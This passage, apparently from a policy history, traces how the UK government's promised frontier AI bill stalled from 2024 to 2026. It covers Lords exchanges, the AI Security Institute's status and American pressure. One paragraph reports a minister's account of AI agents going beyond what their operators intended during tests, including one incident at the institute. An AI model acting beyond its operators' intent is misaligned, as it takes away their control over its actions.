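Burnham's new government dissolved DSIT the following month. The minister Ruth Anderson told the Lords that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had asked for reassurance that it would not lose momentum, since a reorganisation would take about twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The Cabinet Office now announces the institute's appointments, as in its *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT.

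The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it no new basis in law. It remains a team of officials, with more than a hundred technical experts according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). It still relies on companies' goodwill for access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since companies facing contradictory demands from two governments would probably have obeyed their own.

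Its accountability to Parliament is informal too. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which later wrote *Guardrails for growth*, complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. On the same day Narayan (2026), by now minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended during tests. One had happened at the institute itself, which, according to Narayan, stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. By that account the institute behaved responsibly, but it was investigating its own mistake. An Act could have given that task to someone else, or required the institute to report to Parliament every year.

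On 30 November Burnham came close to making the case for powers when he proposed, as one of four principles for an international agreement, that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says only that he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's expertise to support independent evaluation. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a British law to require such testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and he feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it acted alone. Constantin (2026) headlined a report on his interview with the statement that such a law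 was "not something any one country could pass".

That is a serious objection to a power to demand or block models. *Guardrails for growth* recommends closing the gaps but accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a company could respond to an unwelcome duty by launching everywhere else first. The objection does not apply to the promise Jones made about the institute in July 2024, because a permanent remit would have required nothing of any company.

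## The Action Plan, the United States and the delay of the bill

At the start of 2025, ministers had still not opened the consultation that was supposed to come before the AI bill. That January they published Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Peter Kyle presented it to the Commons on 13 January, and Lord Vallance took peers' questions on it three days later, according to Hansard (2025).

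Kyle spoke mostly about expanding Britain's AI infrastructure and industry. He said the government would increase the computing capacity under British control at least twentyfold by 2030. It would create AI growth zones, areas where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire. It would also look for a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data centre that could later grow to 500 megawatts, and would set up a team to support British companies working on frontier AI.

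He did not mention the AI bill, which was meant to bind frontier AI companies. He said a "small number of companies at the frontier of AI" would have outsized influence in the world and that Britain had only a short time to "secure a stake". Six months earlier he had said he would place requirements on almost the same group of developers.

Vallance supplied what Kyle had left out, saying that the government would continue to support AISI and that expert regulators should deal with "the vast majority" of AI at the point of use. He also promised binding requirements, building on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, for the developers of the most powerful models. Lord Markham, a Conservative, had asked for a timeline, but Vallance restated the commitment without giving one.

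Ministers saw no conflict between these rules and growth. On 10 February Vallance told peers that getting regulation right was "good for investment and good for business", according to Hansard (2025). Kyle had similarly argued in July 2024 that a law would end uncertainty for developers. But if a clear law reassures investors, a law that ministers keep announcing and never describe probably worries them. Viscount Camrose told Vallance in the same exchange that the government's silence about its bill was creating "real challenges for AI labs and their customers".

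### How the consultation receded

Most of the later answers were to questions from Lord Holmes, whose own AI bill had lapsed in 2024. He asked Vallance about AI legislation or the Action Plan four times between February and July 2025, and asked Baroness Lloyd in November.

| Date | Minister | What the minister promised |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Vallance | Binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models |
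| 10 February 2025 | Vallance | "Some form of legislation in due course"; ministers still refining the proposals |
| 29 April 2025 | Vallance | "We will launch a consultation later this year" |
| 5 June 2025 | Vallance | "Hope to launch" a consultation before the end of the year |
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | A consultation in preparation, with an update "in due course" |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd | No confirmation of "the timing of any such Bill" |
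| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | An update "should and when" the government brings forward a consultation |

The answer of 29 April (Hansard, 2025) was the firmest of the seven on timing. Five weeks later the wording had changed from "will" to "hope". By July Vallance no longer named a year, which suggests that the government had dropped any timetable it had in April.

Lloyd's answers were a bigger step back, because Vallance had at least said in July that there would be a consultation. She told Holmes that the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". Ministers say this about bills they intend to introduce as well as bills they have dropped, so it proves little on its own. But the government had talked openly about its AI bill for the previous sixteen months, so her refusal to discuss it was a change.

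In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that, 18 months after the election, peers had seen neither a consultation nor a draft. The question that day was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Hansard, Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting. Lloyd's examples, the Information Commissioner's guidance on data protection and a trial scheme for AI medical devices, have little to do with superintelligence.

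### Whether the plan displaced the bill

The government treated the Action Plan and the bill very differently. On 5 June Vallance reported that it had accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, opened applications for growth zones, convened a new AI Energy Council and signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic (Hansard (2025)). In July he spoke of up to £2 billion for AI, including £500 million for the new sovereign AI unit. By then, work on the bill had produced nothing that anyone outside government could read. Anthropic was also one of the few companies the bill was supposed to bind, so the drive for growth gave ministers a reason to stay on good terms with firms they had promised to regulate.

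The bill was late before the Action Plan existed. Vallance had retreated to saying "in due course" in October 2024. The plan did not require ministers to give up on frontier rules, and Vallance promised those rules while presenting it. Clement-Jones, who wanted more regulation than the government did, welcomed the plan's language about regulation helping innovation as "a change of tone", though he called the plan as a whole "a wish list rather than a plan".

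From this record, it seems more likely that the bill lost priority than that ministers decided to replace it with the Action Plan. Because they could always report some progress on the plan, it was easier for them to have nothing to report on the bill.

### Washington and the Paris declaration

A more serious accusation, from a Guardian report in February 2025, was that ministers held the bill back to please Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House on 20 January. According to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, anonymous Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer for this reason. The law firm Lewis Silkin relied on the same report. Its note begins with a "possible shift in policy" but ends by describing a "strategic decision to align more closely with US policies", with no further evidence of such a decision.

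In March, Chi Onwurah said her Commons committee had asked Vallance about the missing bill and whether its absence was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by the American vice-president, JD Vance, and Elon Musk. She did not claim to know the answer. A DSIT spokesperson told the Guardian that ministers were refining their proposals and would consult "in due course", but neither confirmed nor denied that the criticism had played a part.

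The suspicion came largely from the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February. Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech there. Sixty countries signed the summit's declaration, by Clement-Jones's count, but Britain and the United States did not. Vallance gave the official reason in a written answer of 26 February, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. The government had agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. When Baroness Kramer asked him in April which words had stopped Britain from signing, he offered to write to her with the details.

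Britain's stated objection was that the declaration said too little, whereas Vance complained that governments regulated too much. The British reason matches the emphasis on security in Kyle's Munich speech a few days later, but it is also what a government might say if it wanted to stay close to Washington without admitting it. Either way, the declaration created no legal duties, and refusing to sign it did not stop anyone from introducing a bill.

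Unnamed people in the governing party linked the delay to the Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation, but Vallance never confirmed the link in his answers to the Lords. That dislike cannot explain the first delay, in October 2024, because Trump had not yet won the election. It could explain why the bill, already overdue in January 2025, remained delayed. British ministers did confront American technology companies in this period. For instance, Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, backed the regulator Ofcom against Musk's chatbot Grok. But she was enforcing an existing law, which is easier to defend to an ally than passing a new one.

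Jones appears never to have said whether the American position affected the bill. She came closest in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, by calling co-ordination with the EU, the US and others "critical".

### Copyright, scope and caution

Ministers gave other reasons for the delay, and copyright is the best documented. The Action Plan had recommended changing the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying that developers use to gather training material, to make them at least as competitive as the EU's. Clement-Jones called this the plan's major negative and promised to fight any exemption that creators would have to opt out of. Peers then argued about copyright for months as the data bill went through Parliament, and the government had to promise further talks. In November 2025, Clement-Jones asked the minister, Lloyd, whether an AI bill would follow those talks, and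 she said it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until they were over.

But her answer does not explain the delay in the first half of the year. In February, Vallance had treated copyright and frontier models as separate matters, with separate consultations. Copyright could have delayed the frontier bill only if ministers had since recombined the two.

Vallance's remarks suggest that the planned bill grew wider between April and July. In April he said the legislation would leave existing regulators to their own fields and address artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and "new, cutting-edge AI". By 21 July he was talking about "a more widespread AI Bill" and one "that would go across" (Hansard, 2025). A wider bill takes longer to prepare and gives more people a reason to object.

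Vallance used these loose phrases in replies to supplementary questions and may have meant nothing new by them. In April he had already called work on the newest models "cross-cutting", because they would affect every sector. In July, however, he was replying partly to Holmes, who had asked about job applicants rejected by software in a field with no regulator. He told Holmes that some aspects needed looking at "across AI generally" and that this was why the government was consulting, which sounds wider than a bill about a handful of developers.

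In July, Vallance himself stressed caution as the reason for the delay. He agreed that the matter was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Few people would object to that in principle, but it was a weak excuse a year after the King's Speech, when the government had not even published questions for people to answer. Viscount Colville illustrated the risk of waiting by telling Vallance that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without a safety card, which explains how a model has been tested. Companies had agreed to provide these cards.

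These explanations are compatible with each other and with American pressure. Copyright and the bill's growing scope explain more of what ministers said. American pressure is a plausible additional cause, but the only public evidence for it in 2025 came from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

### Her reply of 13 June 2025

During this period, Jones spoke about AI regulation when she closed a Lords debate on why British technology and creative companies struggle to grow. The fullest record is Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025). She praised the Action Plan, said the government would take forward all its recommendations, and announced an extra £1 billion for computing power and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Scotland.

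She recognised "the importance of getting the regulatory framework right, especially around copyright and intellectual property". She said the copyright consultation had drawn over 11,000 responses and the government had not yet decided on its final policy. Transparency about training data was crucial, she said, but it had to be part of "a balanced package" so that Britain did not become uncompetitive in AI development. Her other remarks on regulation were mainly about speeding it up. She commended the Regulatory Innovation Office's work on drones and medical AI. The office was set up in October 2024 to help new products through the approval process.

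She did not mention the frontier bill, although Vallance had told the House about the planned consultation eight days before. This was probably because the debate was about investment and skills. Still, in July 2024 she had answered Holmes's question about copyright by pointing to the coming AI law, while this time, in a long speech, she discussed copyright without mentioning the law.

### Jones on the back benches

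Jones spoke as a backbencher when Holmes put his question to Lloyd on 17 November 2025. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), she asked for reassurance that the government was "regularly stress-testing" the threat of people misusing AI, and that Britain would therefore have no "catastrophic incidents". She also asked whether the lessons from the stress tests, "if they exist", would inform any future legislation.

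Lloyd replied that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and was working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science laboratory. She said AISI's research would "continue to inform our approach". Her answer described model testing, but Jones had asked more broadly whether the country could cope with an attack. Lloyd did not say that anyone was rehearsing for one, and she did not mention legislation in this reply.

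Jones got further on 3 March 2026, when Kendall, Vallance and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant at DSIT, gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee, which she had joined by then. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) shows Jones pressing Kendall first about the department's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. She remarked that government departments "always have units" and asked how many people worked in this one and whether it would do anything besides research. Mian said the team was growing but gave no number.

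Near the end of the session, she raised AISI. She recalled that "at one point" there had been talk of putting it on a statutory footing, but did not mention that she was one of the ministers who had promised this. She asked whether the government still intended to regulate frontier AI by statute and, if not, how the institute could stop something "really dangerous" from spreading.

Mian answered that the institute relied on collaboration with the companies, which had responded well to its findings and strengthened their models' safeguards. He said much of that work had to stay private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. Kendall then talked about children using chatbots, a gap in the Online Safety Act that she was going to close through other bills. Jones asked whether the plan was therefore to proceed "case by case, rather than have an overall statutory responsibility".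 Kendall said yes, the government was "definitely looking at individual cases" where it could see problems, and "that is our approach".

No minister had come so close before to saying that the 2024 plan was over. Kendall was short of time and had just been speaking about chatbots, so she may have had only those in mind. But Jones had asked plainly about the institute and the frontier, posing a choice that two years of oral questions had failed to settle, and Kendall did not say that the AI bill was still coming.

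### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Andy Burnham's government, which dissolved DSIT that July, has not revived the bill. In his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. He listed new work on cyber defence and incidents involving AI agents, and said Vallance was chairing an AI Taskforce that reported to the prime minister. He did not mention a frontier AI bill. Baroness Twycross, who had told peers in 2024 that self-regulation was not enough, repeated his statement in the Lords.

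Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day. Four days earlier, Breese had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

The law he had in mind was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords and protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it modestly, as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in a hostile opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads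 it far more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

Both descriptions may be accurate, since a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. If Smith is right, the clause would go further than anything Jones described in 2024, though indirectly. It would cover developers because of who used their models, whereas the AI bill was to apply according to how powerful a model was. Jones had promised public consultation before legislation, but the consultation with industry was to follow the amendment, which Smith complained Parliament would have about one day to examine.

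The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the cyber bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament. Meanwhile, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had concluded that Britain had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Its MPs wanted several measures at once, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

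Reynolds rejected a frontier law on 6 December for fear of losing access to new models. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a regulator were created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. American influence was therefore an open part of the argument by the end of 2026, but in a different form from the accusation of 2025. Reynolds said on television that he was worried about what Britain might lose. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

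In support of Reynolds's side, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some idea of the risk. Developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The difference is only four percentage points, even though the EU has the AI Act and Britain has no frontier law. But the EU is a much larger market, and a developer that puts up with European rules to reach it might not do the same for Britain.
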